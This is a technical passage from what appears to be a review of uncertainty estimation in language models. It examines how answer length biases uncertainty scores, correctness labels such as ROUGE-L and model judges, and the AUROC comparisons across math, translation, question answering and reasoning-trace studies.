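This correction replaces a score's original slope with $-\delta$, which on GSM8K is +0.277 for Llama and +0.190 for Gemma. A score that already rises with length at about that rate should gain little, and one that falls with length should gain a lot. The measured gains follow this pattern. In the table, the gain is the increase in the prediction-rejection ratio, averaged over the two models. *Sample disagreement* is based on how little the wording of several sampled answers overlaps.

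| Score | Slope, Llama | Slope, Gemma | PRR gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence surprisal | +0.42 | +0.32 | 0.00 |
| Predictive entropy | +0.27 | +0.27 | 0.00 |
| Sample disagreement | +0.22 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Predictive entropy, length-normalized | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.10 | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| Length-normalized surprisal | −0.11 | −0.10 | +0.09 |

The averages over tokens improved the most because they had assigned lower uncertainty to long solutions, which are wrong more often on GSM8K. Length-normalized surprisal rose from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma. Before the regression, it scored below plain sequence surprisal (0.32 for Llama and 0.30 for Gemma), so dividing by length had made the score worse here.

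It is less clear how much of this gain comes from removing a bias. The corrected score adds a prediction of accuracy from length alone, learned from labels that the original score did not use. A fair test would compare the corrected score with length alone and with the residual alone, but Vashurin and colleagues report neither for GSM8K.

The correction also depends on the relative scale of score and quality. Suppose a short solution has a residual of 0.10 and a long one has a residual of 0, with the same expected accuracies as before. The corrected scores are −0.644 and −0.576, so the long solution is more uncertain. If the scores were recorded in units ten times smaller, the first residual would be 1.0 and the corrected scores would be 0.256 and −0.576, making the short solution more uncertain. Vashurin and colleagues plot normalized scores but don't explain how they put score and quality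 on a common scale for this formula, so anyone reusing the method has to decide how to do that first.

A regression can avoid this problem by predicting correctness from the score and length together, so that the labels determine how much weight each gets. *UMAS* (2026), which studies systems of several language-model agents, uses such a regression as a check. It first predicts correctness from length, then adds the uncertainty score and measures how much the AUROC improves.

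The regression does not need many labels. Vashurin and colleagues repeated the fit with 500 labelled outputs, chosen to cover the range of lengths evenly, and no PRR on GSM8K or XSum changed by more than 0.01. They first dropped the shortest and longest 5% of outputs, because a few extreme lengths can change the slope of the fitted line.

### Gains on translation

For translation, Vashurin and colleagues assumed that quality does not depend on length and used plain subtraction. Under COMET, the average PRR gain was 0.09 for sequence surprisal, 0.05 for length-normalized surprisal and 0.08 for mean token entropy. Sample disagreement, which has only a weak length trend, did not improve, as expected. The largest gain, 0.18, was for sequence surprisal under MetricX, another trained model that rates translations. On XSum, where they used the version with a quality trend, the gains were at most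 0.03.

A gain says nothing about where a score started. Averaging their detailed results over the 24 combinations of model and dataset gives these PRRs:

| Score | COMET, before | COMET, after | MetricX, before | MetricX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence surprisal | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Length-normalized surprisal | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

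Under MetricX, regression improves sequence surprisal by 0.18 to 0.38, but dividing by length reaches 0.41 without any fitting. Under COMET, regression does slightly better than division, 0.44 against 0.42. Doing both is better than either alone, and mean token entropy with the correction is the best of the three under both metrics. Someone who already divides by length can therefore realistically expect to gain a few hundredths, or up to 0.08 with mean token entropy.

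The paper's main results compare the best of seven scores before correction with the best of seven after it, separately for each model, dataset and quality metric. The preprint printed identical results for MetricX and a third metric, XCOMET, but the conference version corrects this. The best corrected score was higher in 60 of the 72 translation comparisons, lower in eight and tied in four. These comparisons are hard to use in practice because the best score before correction may not be the best after it, and nobody knows in advance which score will be best. On GSM8K with Gemma, for example, the best result rose only from 0.39 to 0.40. The scores that reached 0.39 need several sampled answers, while mean token entropy could reach 0.40 after correction with a single answer. The main comparison doesn't show this saving in computation, though the correction requires labelling some examples.

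### Is translation quality flat?

Plain subtraction assumes that translation quality does not change with length. Vashurin and colleagues write that the trends are near zero and mostly not statistically significant, but 47 of the 72 slopes they list for three quality metrics have a p-value below 0.05. The 72 slopes range from −0.176 to +0.170, which is small compared with the slopes for sequence surprisal (0.20 to 0.63) but not compared with those for length-normalized surprisal (−0.17 to 0).

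On Finnish–English translations by EuroLLM 9B, a model built for European languages, the slope of quality against length is +0.007 under COMET and +0.170 under XCOMET. If XCOMET is right, longer translations are better there, so a fall in the uncertainty score with length is partly justified and subtracting the trend would remove useful information. The correction did harm in eight comparisons. Five of these are on Finnish–English, including those for all three models under XCOMET, where the best PRR fell by 0.02 or 0.03.

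This explanation doesn't account for the 2019 Russian–English dataset, where XCOMET also rates longer translations higher, with slopes of 0.09 to 0.135, yet the correction raised the best PRR for Llama from 0.37 to 0.51. One reason may be that Vashurin and colleagues fitted these slopes to average values at each length. Unless the fit weights each average by its number of outputs, a few very long translations can count as much as hundreds of ordinary ones.

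### Where a straight line fits badly

Suppose the token scores in an answer of $L$ tokens add up to a starting amount $a$ plus $h$ per token. Linear regression on length then removes the trend in the sum completely, but not the trend in the average, $h + a/L$, because it is curved. With $a = 1$ and $h = 0.05$, answers of 5, 10, 20 and 50 tokens have averages of 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07. The best line through these points leaves residuals of about +0.06, −0.03, −0.05 and +0.02. All four answers have the same $a$ and $h$, so they should get the same corrected score, but the shortest and longest look more uncertain than the middle two.

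A plot of the corrected scores for German–English is consistent with this. The slope for sequence surprisal goes from 0.45 to 0.00. The slope for length-normalized surprisal only goes from −0.14 to −0.06, and that for mean token entropy from −0.18 to −0.07. (The slopes before correction are steeper than the −0.076 and −0.113 given earlier for the same model and dataset, and Vashurin and colleagues do not say why.)

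They also tried curves. The averages below are for Llama on the eight translation datasets, under COMET.

| Score | No correction | Line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence surprisal | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Length-normalized surprisal | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

They conclude that curves bring no consistent improvement, which is fair, and a line is easier to fit. The quadratic results are strange, though. A quadratic can take the shape of any line, so it should fit the training data at least as well, yet it loses most of the gain for the two token averages, while the cubic recovers it. Without an explanation for this, it is hard to be sure that the gains come only from a better description of the length trend.

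A linear fit can also fail when the data mix tasks. For Llama, the slope of sequence surprisal is 0.445 on German–English translation and 0.142 on XSum summarization, each on that dataset's own length scale. A single line fitted to both tasks would be wrong for both, so an operator would have to fit one for each task and model. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a linear fit may also be insufficient for multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can change between phases of the solution.

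### Knowing whether length is informative

The user has to decide beforehand whether to keep a quality trend, and the wrong choice can make the score worse at predicting errors. In the extreme case of a score that consists only of length, the residual is zero for every answer, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 however well length predicts errors, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out. Any other score loses the part of its signal that is linear in length.

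That part can be large. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that, for one model and dataset, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained hallucinations, against 85% of the longest fifth. A relationship like this cannot be detected from unlabelled scores. Sequence surprisal would rise with length even if longer responses were no more likely to contain hallucinations, and the regression cannot separate that increase from the increase due to harder questions.

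A user with labels can check for an effect of length by comparing answers only with others of similar length. *UMAS* sorts answers into four groups by length, computes the AUROC within each group, and averages the results. Length alone, used as the score, had an AUROC of 0.663 over all answers and 0.560 within the groups. Grouping doesn't assume a linear trend, but 0.560 is still above chance, so four groups are too coarse to remove the effect of length entirely.

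The quality labels may have their own length trend. COMET, XCOMET and MetricX are trained models, and *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that models of this type penalize long translations when used to estimate translation quality. Training a version of MetricX to predict errors per unit of length reduced the bias on longer texts. If a quality metric penalizes long outputs, the fitted quality trend will include that penalty, and the correction will add it to the uncertainty score.

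## When the answer key also favours short answers

Most tests of uncertainty scores use question answering, where a correctness function compares each answer with a short reference answer. Many of these functions mark longer answers down even when the extra words are harmless. Sequence surprisal also rates longer answers as more uncertain. Because the score and the labels share this bias, they agree with each other more often than the score agrees with the truth, and the measured AUROC is too high.

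Santilli, Goliński and colleagues call this a *mutual bias* in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) and ask how far it distorts published rankings of uncertainty scores.

### Why a correct sentence can fail

*ROUGE-L* is the most common correctness function among the papers they list. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in the answer and the reference, even if other words come in between. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall $R$. Most researchers use the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only if both $P$ and $R$ are high.

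If an answer of $n$ words contains a reference of $r$ words in full, the precision is $r/n$ and the recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{n+r}$$

With the reference "Paris", "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or about 0.29. The cutoff for counting an answer as correct is often 0.5. The table gives the longest correct answer that still passes.

| Threshold | One-word reference | Two-word reference |
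|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 words | 6 words |
| 0.3 | 5 words | 11 words |
| 0.1 | 19 words | 38 words |

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that most references in the question-answering datasets they examined have one or two words. An accurate answer written as a complete sentence will therefore often fail the 0.5 threshold. The false answer "12 March 1921" passes, with a score of 0.67 against the reference "12 March 1912".

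Santilli and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with six other functions:

- *ROUGE-1* and *SQuAD F1* use the same F1 formula but ignore word order.
- *BERTScore* matches each token of one text to the most similar token of the other, using vectors from the language model BERT, and computes an F1 from the similarities. Extra words with no counterpart in the reference can still lower it.
- *SentenceBERT* turns each text into a single vector and measures how similar the two vectors are.
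- AlignScore, the trained model that Vashurin and colleagues used for summaries, rates how well the answer agrees with the reference.
- A *model judge* is a language model that sees the question, the reference and the answer, and replies yes or no to the question whether the two mean the same.

### Random errors and biased errors

Every correctness function makes some mistakes. Their effect on AUROC depends on whether they are related to the uncertainty score.

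Let $A$ be the AUROC that a score would get with perfect labels. Of the answers labelled correct, a fraction $a$ really are correct, and of those labelled wrong, a fraction $b$ really are wrong. Measuring AUROC amounts to drawing one answer from each group and checking whether the one labelled correct has the lower uncertainty. Suppose that, among truly correct answers and among truly wrong ones, the labelling errors have nothing to do with the score. A pair then falls into one of three cases:

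- Both labels are right, with probability $ab$. The score puts the pair in the expected order with probability $A$.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$. The two answers have swapped groups, so the probability is $1-A$.
- One label is wrong. Both answers are then truly correct or both truly wrong, and the probability is 0.5.

Adding these up and simplifying gives the measured AUROC:

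$$\hat{A} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(A - 0.5)$$

The errors pull every score toward 0.5 by the same factor. With enough data, the ranking of the scores stays the same as long as $a + b$ is greater than 1. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the special case where half the answers are correct and each label flips with probability $p$, which gives $\hat{A} = (1-2p)A + p$. With one label in ten flipped, scores of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66.

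Random label errors move AUROC further toward 0.5 when correct and wrong answers are unequal in number. If 90% of the answers are correct and one label in ten flips at random, half of the answers labelled wrong are actually correct, and an AUROC of 0.80 falls to 0.65.

The calculation fails if the correctness function's errors are related to the uncertainty score. If the function tends to accept wrong answers with low uncertainty and reject correct answers with high uncertainty, the expected order becomes more likely in all three cases, and the measured AUROC rises above the value in the formula. If the function has the opposite tendency, the AUROC falls below that value. The size of the shift depends on the score, so the ranking of scores can change, and collecting more data doesn't help.

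Santilli and colleagues write that labelling errors in a score's favour push its measured AUROC above the true one. Their proof doesn't quite show this, because the inequality compares the measured value with the noisy value from the formula, which is already closer to 0.5 than the true value is. If the true AUROC is 1, labelling errors can only lower the measured one. Their conclusion about rankings still holds.

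Length is one possible source of such errors, but anything that affects both the score and the labels can cause them. Santilli and colleagues mention rare words, which raise an answer's surprisal and make it less likely to overlap with the reference.

### Eight answers

Suppose there are four short answers and four long ones, with equal lengths within each group. Two answers in each group are correct. The uncertainty score is length alone, so every long answer counts as more uncertain than every short one.

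There are 16 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The score orders the pair correctly in the four where the correct answer is shorter, and incorrectly in the four where it is longer. The other eight are ties, which count one half each. The AUROC is (4 + 8 × ½)/16 = 0.5, as expected for a score unrelated to correctness here.

If the correctness function now marks the two long correct answers wrong, the correct group has two short answers and the wrong group has two short answers and four long ones. Of the 12 pairs, eight are in the right order and four are ties, so the AUROC is (8 + 2)/12 = 0.83.

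The table also includes a perfect score, which gives all four correct answers the same low uncertainty and all four wrong answers the same high uncertainty. The last column has the same number of labelling errors, but they are spread evenly across the two lengths.

| Score | True labels | Two long correct answers marked wrong | One short and one long correct answer marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
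| Length alone | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Perfect score | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The perfect score drops to 0.83 when the errors are unrelated to length, but it still beats length by a wide margin. If the errors all fall on long answers, the two scores tie, and benchmark results would not distinguish the perfect score from length, which is useless.

### The test on real answers

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with the seven correctness functions on four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA). Four models with about 7 billion parameters each (Falcon, Qwen2.5 and two versions of Mistral) generated the answers. The prompt asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which makes it hard for a correct answer to pass a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5.

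Four people also labelled each of 450 answers by the Qwen model, taken from all the datasets except SQuAD. The model judge (a larger Qwen model) and AlignScore agreed best with the human labels. Next came ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which accepts an answer only if it contains the whole reference. Most of the other functions agreed poorly, and some did not agree at all because their thresholds were badly chosen. The best threshold also differed between datasets, so no single value would fix the problem.

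The ranking of the uncertainty methods changed with the correctness function. The ranks of sequence probability, perplexity and *probes* (small classifiers trained on the model's internal activations) changed the most. The clearest evidence for a mutual bias comes from two baselines that use only the number of tokens or characters in the answer. They were competitive with the uncertainty methods under the overlap and embedding functions, but came last under AlignScore and the model judge. The three functions that agreed best with people also gave more stable rankings.

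Several of the uncertainty scores correlated strongly with length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports rank correlations of magnitude 0.9 for sequence probability and 0.7 for perplexity, although its sign for sequence probability is the opposite of what Santilli and colleagues describe.

The human labels can also be wrong. Annotators were told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore what they knew about the subject, so an error in the reference becomes an error in the label. Ielanskyi and colleagues examined the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their model judges disagreed most, and found obvious faults in most of these questions or their references. One reference reads "(Wild) at", probably for "wild cat", and one question asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year".

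### Length under better labels

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) repeats the comparison with different models and supports part of this result. It labels answers with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. These are the AUROCs on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries:

| Score | Model | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Mistral 7B | 0.852 | 0.584 |
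| Semantic entropy | Mistral 7B | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.778 | 0.742 |

On Mistral's answers, perplexity goes from slightly better than semantic entropy to much worse. The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score, but this divides by the new value. Dividing by the old value gives 31%. On Llama's answers, perplexity's score hardly changes, and on TriviaQA it rises from 0.733 to 0.789.

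Length doesn't fully explain these differences. The reported correlation between perplexity and length is 0.841 for Llama, where the labels made little difference, and −0.423 for Mistral, where they made a large difference. A simple length bias should have made the labels matter more for Llama than for Mistral.

Another experiment in the same paper isolates length more directly by repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no new claim. One repetition raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.935, and four raised it to 0.964. No answer above 100 tokens passed the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not it was accurate. This is consistent with the F1 formula, under which a 100-word answer needs a reference of at least 18 words to reach 0.3.

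The paper's results under a model judge conflict with those of Santilli and colleagues. Averaged over three datasets, length alone had an AUROC of 0.693 on Mistral's answers, above perplexity at 0.635 and not far below semantic entropy at 0.732. On Llama's answers, length had an AUROC of 0.671, against 0.784 for perplexity. Wrong answers tended to be longer in these data, so length did help identify errors. Refusals may explain some of this, because the judge's labels count them as wrong and they may be longer than short factual answers. Either way, a strong length baseline is not enough to show that the labels are biased.

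### What a model judge can get wrong

Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model to judge correctness where possible, after checking its judgments against human labels for the task. ROUGE-L recall takes less compute and does not penalize extra words, but an answer that lists several candidates still passes if one of them is right.

A model judge can also share errors with the uncertainty score. Suppose the same model answers a question, rates its confidence and then grades the answer. If it confuses two people with similar names, it may be confident in the wrong name and also accept it as matching the reference. The evaluation then treats the high confidence as justified, even though the answer is wrong. Santilli and colleagues expect the damage to be limited because good judges rarely make mistakes. Their own benchmark has some of this risk, though, because one of the probes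 was trained on labels from the same Qwen model that later graded it.

Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, measured how labelling errors affect the ranking of uncertainty scores. They collected human labels for four models' answers to questions from TriviaQA and AmbigQA. They split AmbigQA into ambiguous and unambiguous questions, which made three question sets and 12 combinations of model and question set. For each combination, they ranked seven uncertainty scores by AUROC, once with human labels and once with automatic ones.

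Their main conclusion is that labelling errors harm the best scores most. Some of this is unavoidable, because the formula above lowers a high AUROC more than a low one, and a score that ranks first on 100 answers probably does so partly by luck. But their results also differ sharply between types of score. The table covers the least accurate correctness functions, such as exact match and strict overlap thresholds.

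| Best score with human labels | Combinations | Average rank with the least accurate functions | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability, with or without length normalization | 3 | 1.2 to 2.1 | +0.03 to +0.15 |
| Stated confidence, self-evaluation or agreement among samples | 9 | 4.4 to 6.4 | −0.37 to +0.03 |

Token-probability scores stayed near the top under poor labels, while the other scores dropped to the middle or bottom. There are only three cases, but the ranges don't overlap. Length may not be the only reason, since the length-normalized version also gained. Exact match accepts only the standard wording of an answer, which is probably also the wording the model gives the highest token probabilities.

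An accurate judge reduces these errors but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of the uncertainty scores. Ilia and Aziz found that functions whose labels agreed about equally well with human labels still ranked the scores considerably differently. They therefore recommend ranking the scores on a small sample, once with human labels and once with the judge's labels, and comparing the two rankings.

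An overlap function can also do well if the threshold suits the answers. On Llama 8B's answers to TriviaQA, the three best functions were two model judges and ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.1. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) likewise finds ROUGE-L acceptable for short answers. One of the researchers chose the better answer in each pair and checked whether ROUGE-L scored the same one higher. The check used only 50 pairs per dataset. Comparing pairs also requires no threshold, so the check avoids the source of much of the trouble with ROUGE-L.

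### Averaging judges and avoiding them

Ielanskyi and colleagues show how much an uncertainty score's ranking can depend on the choice of correctness function. They counted how often each score ranked in the top three, first using an average over several model judges and then using whichever function favored that score most.

| Score | Average over judges | Most favorable function |
|---|---|---|
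| Sequence surprisal | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Length-normalized surprisal | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| Largest token surprisal | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Length of the answer | 0.312 | 0.562 |

By picking the best of many noisy results, a researcher who wanted to promote sequence surprisal could get it into the top three in 69% of cases instead of 38%, without changing the score itself. Not all of this increase is due to bias, because picking results this way would improve the ranking of almost any score.

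Ielanskyi and colleagues first recommend using several judge models and prompts, computing the AUROC separately for each, and averaging the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, which is about as large as many differences between methods. Averaging over four judges halved it, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. This pattern would appear with any pool of judges, because they were drawn at random with replacement, and the standard deviation of an average of four such draws is always half that of one. Averaging reduces the errors on which judges differ, but if all of them prefer the same style of answer, the average has the same preference.

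For that reason, their second recommendation, to use tasks where a program can check the answer exactly, may be more important. They ran unit tests on generated code and checked whether generated texts met fixed constraints. They also suggest tests that need no correctness labels, such as whether uncertainty rises when someone shuffles words in the source text or asks a question that the text cannot answer. These tests measure something slightly different, because a score can change when the input is damaged and still miss ordinary factual errors. To combine the results, they rate the uncertainty scores with the Elo system from chess, comparing each pair of scores on a model and dataset and counting the one with the higher AUROC as the winner.

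Grades can depend on response length even when answers are checked exactly. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* grades multiple-choice answers by the option letter and marks a response wrong if it contains no valid letter. For one Gemma model, 5% of responses on the benchmark MMLU-Pro had no valid letter, and those responses tended to be longer (correlation 0.475).

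Grouping answers by length, as in the previous section, can also help someone who has only the old labels. In the eight-answer example, length alone has an AUROC of 0.5 within the short group, and the perfect score has an AUROC of 1. The long group can't be used, because the biased labels mark all four of its answers wrong. Grouping therefore recovers the right ranking here, but uses only half the data. When *UMAS* applied this check to its own benchmark, every method except perplexity lost some AUROC, but the ranking stayed the same.

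### Which earlier results to reread

Results are most doubtful where sequence surprisal, or an entropy built from it, did well under labels based on word overlap. Santilli and colleagues suspect that such labels explain the high rank of sequence probability in the original LM-Polygraph benchmark from 2023. Kuhn and colleagues also used ROUGE-L when they introduced semantic entropy, as did the original paper on SAR, a method that weights tokens by relevance. Because these labels favor sequence surprisal, a gain over it may be real, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

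Overlap labels can distort comparisons between the sum and the average of token surprisals. They help a score that rises with length and hurt one that falls with length, so they can make length normalization look worse than it is. But Ielanskyi and colleagues found that normalization did harm in nearly all their settings, including those with exact checks, and helped only in detecting damaged input. The case against it therefore doesn't depend on overlap labels alone.

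The GSM8K results from the previous section are safer, because the wording of a math solution doesn't affect whether the final number is right. For many other results, the published papers don't give enough information to tell whether they are similarly safe. Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automatic labels, but only 14 of those compared the labels with human judgments.

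## Length as signal or shortcut in reasoning, agent and image tasks

A *reasoning model* writes out its working, called the *reasoning trace*, before it gives a final answer. Traces can run to thousands of tokens. Hard problems tend to produce longer traces and more errors, so trace length can predict failure even though it doesn't measure how strongly the model favors its answer.

This makes length harder to dismiss than in the example "The capital of France is Paris", where the extra words were padding. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with traces of 500 tokens and gets 90 right, and answers 100 hard questions with traces of 5,000 tokens and gets 40 right. Trace length, used as an uncertainty score, has an AUROC of 0.77. Withholding the 100 long answers raises accuracy on the answers given from 65% to 90%. Within either group, however, every trace has the same length, so the AUROC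 is 0.5.

A score that detected difficulty perfectly and ignored length would have exactly the same overall AUROC and within-group AUROC as a token counter, so neither measure can be used to tell them apart.

### Trace length as a confidence score

Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, compared trace length with *verbalized confidence* (asking the model how sure it is) on six reasoning models derived from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family. Averaged over ten question sets and three prompts, the two scores had AUROCs within 0.03 of each other for every model. Putting the scores on a common scale and adding them gave the best result in 110 of 120 cases for the larger models, so each contains some information that the other lacks.

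For OpenThinker2, one of the larger models, they also report sequence probability. It had an average AUROC of 0.744, against 0.728 for trace length. Sequence probability was ahead on all ten question sets, but only by 0.006 to 0.034. Such a small gap is less surprising if we split the sequence surprisal into length and average surprisal:

$$\ln S = \ln L + \ln \frac{S}{L}$$

If the traces differ tenfold in length and twofold in average surprisal, length largely determines their ranking.

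Devic and colleagues attribute much of the signal to *forking tokens*, such as "maybe" and "wait", where the model's next-token distribution has high entropy on average. Counting the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy gave an AUROC of 0.738 for OpenThinker2. Counting a single token, usually "maybe", gave 0.724, but they used the correctness labels to pick the best token for each question set. The number of forking tokens also rises with trace length, with a median rank correlation well above 0.8. A longer trace has more room for tokens of every kind, so it is hard to tell whether forking tokens explain the signal from length or the reverse.

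They also tested whether length only reflects difficulty. On 10,000 math problems with difficulty ratings from GPT-4o, trace length still predicted errors better than chance among problems with the same rating. This is good evidence that length does more than reproduce the ratings, but problems with the same rating can differ in how hard they are for the model being tested.

The other explanation is a side effect of training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models, divides each answer's contribution to training by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. This could teach the model to write more when it is wrong. Devic and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. The average AUROC of trace length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with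 Dr. GRPO, so the division isn't needed for the improvement. Both gains are small and leave this model far below OpenThinker2.

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training, but *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* disputes this. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for all eight models tested. The mean was 0.872 for models with reasoning training and 0.878 for those without, and the highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training. These results contradicted the paper's preregistered prediction.

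Its explanation is that length predicts errors when a task produces enough variation in length. This could reconcile the two results, because Devic and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice and factual questions, which an ordinary model may answer at roughly the same length each time. With math, even an ordinary model needs more steps for some problems than for others.

Length also transfers poorly between benchmarks. In the same paper, its AUROC fell by 0.079 to 0.220, depending on the model, when it was fitted on one benchmark and applied to another. No other signal in the comparison lost as much.

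On some tasks, longer traces come with slightly better answers. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), Claude Opus 4.5's F1 score rises from 0.50 for the shortest quarter of its traces to 0.58 for the longest. Most of the other models also show a modest rise, though the correlations are below 0.2. A May 2026 study of hallucination benchmarks found no recurring dependence on length, and *SELFDOUBT* describes trace length as inconsistent across models. Using length as a score therefore requires checking the direction and strength of its relationship to answer quality on the task at hand.

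### What TokUR gains by not dividing

If length carries information about errors, dividing a score by length should make the score worse. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly on math problems.

Their method, TokUR, adds small random changes to the weights in a model's attention layers and compares the next-token distributions of the altered copies. Write $p_m$ for the distribution from copy $m$ at some position, $\bar{p}$ for the average over $M$ copies, and $H$ for entropy. TokUR computes three quantities:

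$$\text{total} = H[\bar{p}], \qquad \text{aleatoric} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m], \qquad \text{epistemic} = \text{total} - \text{aleatoric}$$

The epistemic part measures disagreement among the copies. Suppose there are two possible tokens and two copies. If both copies give each token a probability of 0.5, the total and the aleatoric part are both 0.69 and the epistemic part is 0. If one copy gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, the total is still 0.69, but the aleatoric part is 0.33 and the epistemic part is 0.37.

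TokUR scores a whole answer by summing one of these quantities over all its tokens, without dividing by length. The table shows how this choice affects the AUROC for Llama 3.2 1B on MATH500 (the same competition problems), GSM8K and 5,000 harder problems from DeepScaleR. *Self-Certainty*, a confidence score, measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform.

| Score | Combined by | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
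|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token surprisal | Average | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |
| Token surprisal | Sum | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| TokUR, total | Average | 0.571 | 0.709 | 0.562 |
| TokUR, total | Sum | 0.806 | 0.751 | 0.836 |
| TokUR, epistemic | Average | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| TokUR, epistemic | Sum | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Self-Certainty | Average | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.719 |
| Self-Certainty | Sum | 0.238 | 0.344 | 0.213 |
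| Length alone | – | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |

Dividing by length lowers token surprisal's performance by 0.24 on MATH500 and 0.29 on DeepScaleR, to just above chance on both. TokUR's performance falls by nearly as much. On these two datasets, length alone performs better than every average in the table. On GSM8K the differences are smaller, and length alone performs worse than the averages of surprisal and of TokUR's total uncertainty.

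In TokUR's main results, Zhang and colleagues compare TokUR's sum with the average log-likelihood. On MATH500, TokUR scores 0.806 and log-likelihood scores 0.554. If both scores are sums, the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.013. With sums, the gap is also 0.014 on GSM8K and 0.009 on DeepScaleR, and for the larger Llama 3.1 8B it is between 0.007 and 0.012 on all three datasets. Nearly all of TokUR's advantage over log-likelihood therefore comes from summing instead of averaging. The altered copies, which need extra passes through the model, add about 0.01.

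Summed Self-Certainty treats longer answers as safer, because each token adds to confidence instead of uncertainty. Reversing the direction of a score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, so ranking answers by length alone, with longer ones treated as safer, would give AUROCs of 0.237, 0.343 and 0.213 on the three datasets. Summed Self-Certainty gets 0.238, 0.344 and 0.213. It therefore probably reflects little more than token count, used in the wrong direction for these tasks.

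Llama 3.2 1B is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so the strong result for length alone is further evidence that reasoning training is not necessary.

Zhang and colleagues also used TokUR to choose among several answers to the same question, and there they did divide by length. The two choices are compatible because length partly reflects difficulty when the questions differ, but not when all the answers are to one question and its difficulty is fixed.

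One test in the TokUR paper sorted 5,500 math questions into 11 levels of difficulty, based on how often another model, Qwen2.5 3B, failed them in ten attempts. Wrong answers had higher TokUR uncertainty than right ones at every level, although the AUROC tended to fall as the questions got harder. TokUR scores therefore reflect more than question difficulty. They could still reflect length, because a wrong answer can be longer than a right one at the same level of difficulty.

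### Comparing answers of similar length

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared uncertainty scores among responses of similar length. The study ran three reasoning models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small) on 1,000 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH, SuperGPQA and TriviaQA. Wrong responses were longer on all four benchmarks, with a median length 1.33 to 4.79 times that of correct ones.

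For each model, benchmark and run, Braun and colleagues sorted the responses into ten groups by token count, computed the AUROC within each group, and averaged the results. The table gives averages over the three models. They call mean token entropy "predictive entropy". *P(True)* uses the probability of the model's reply when it is asked whether its own answer is true. *SentenceSAR* samples ten answers and gives more weight to those that resemble the others in meaning.

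| Score | All responses | Within length groups |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| SentenceSAR | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |
| Length-normalized surprisal | 0.669 | 0.653 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

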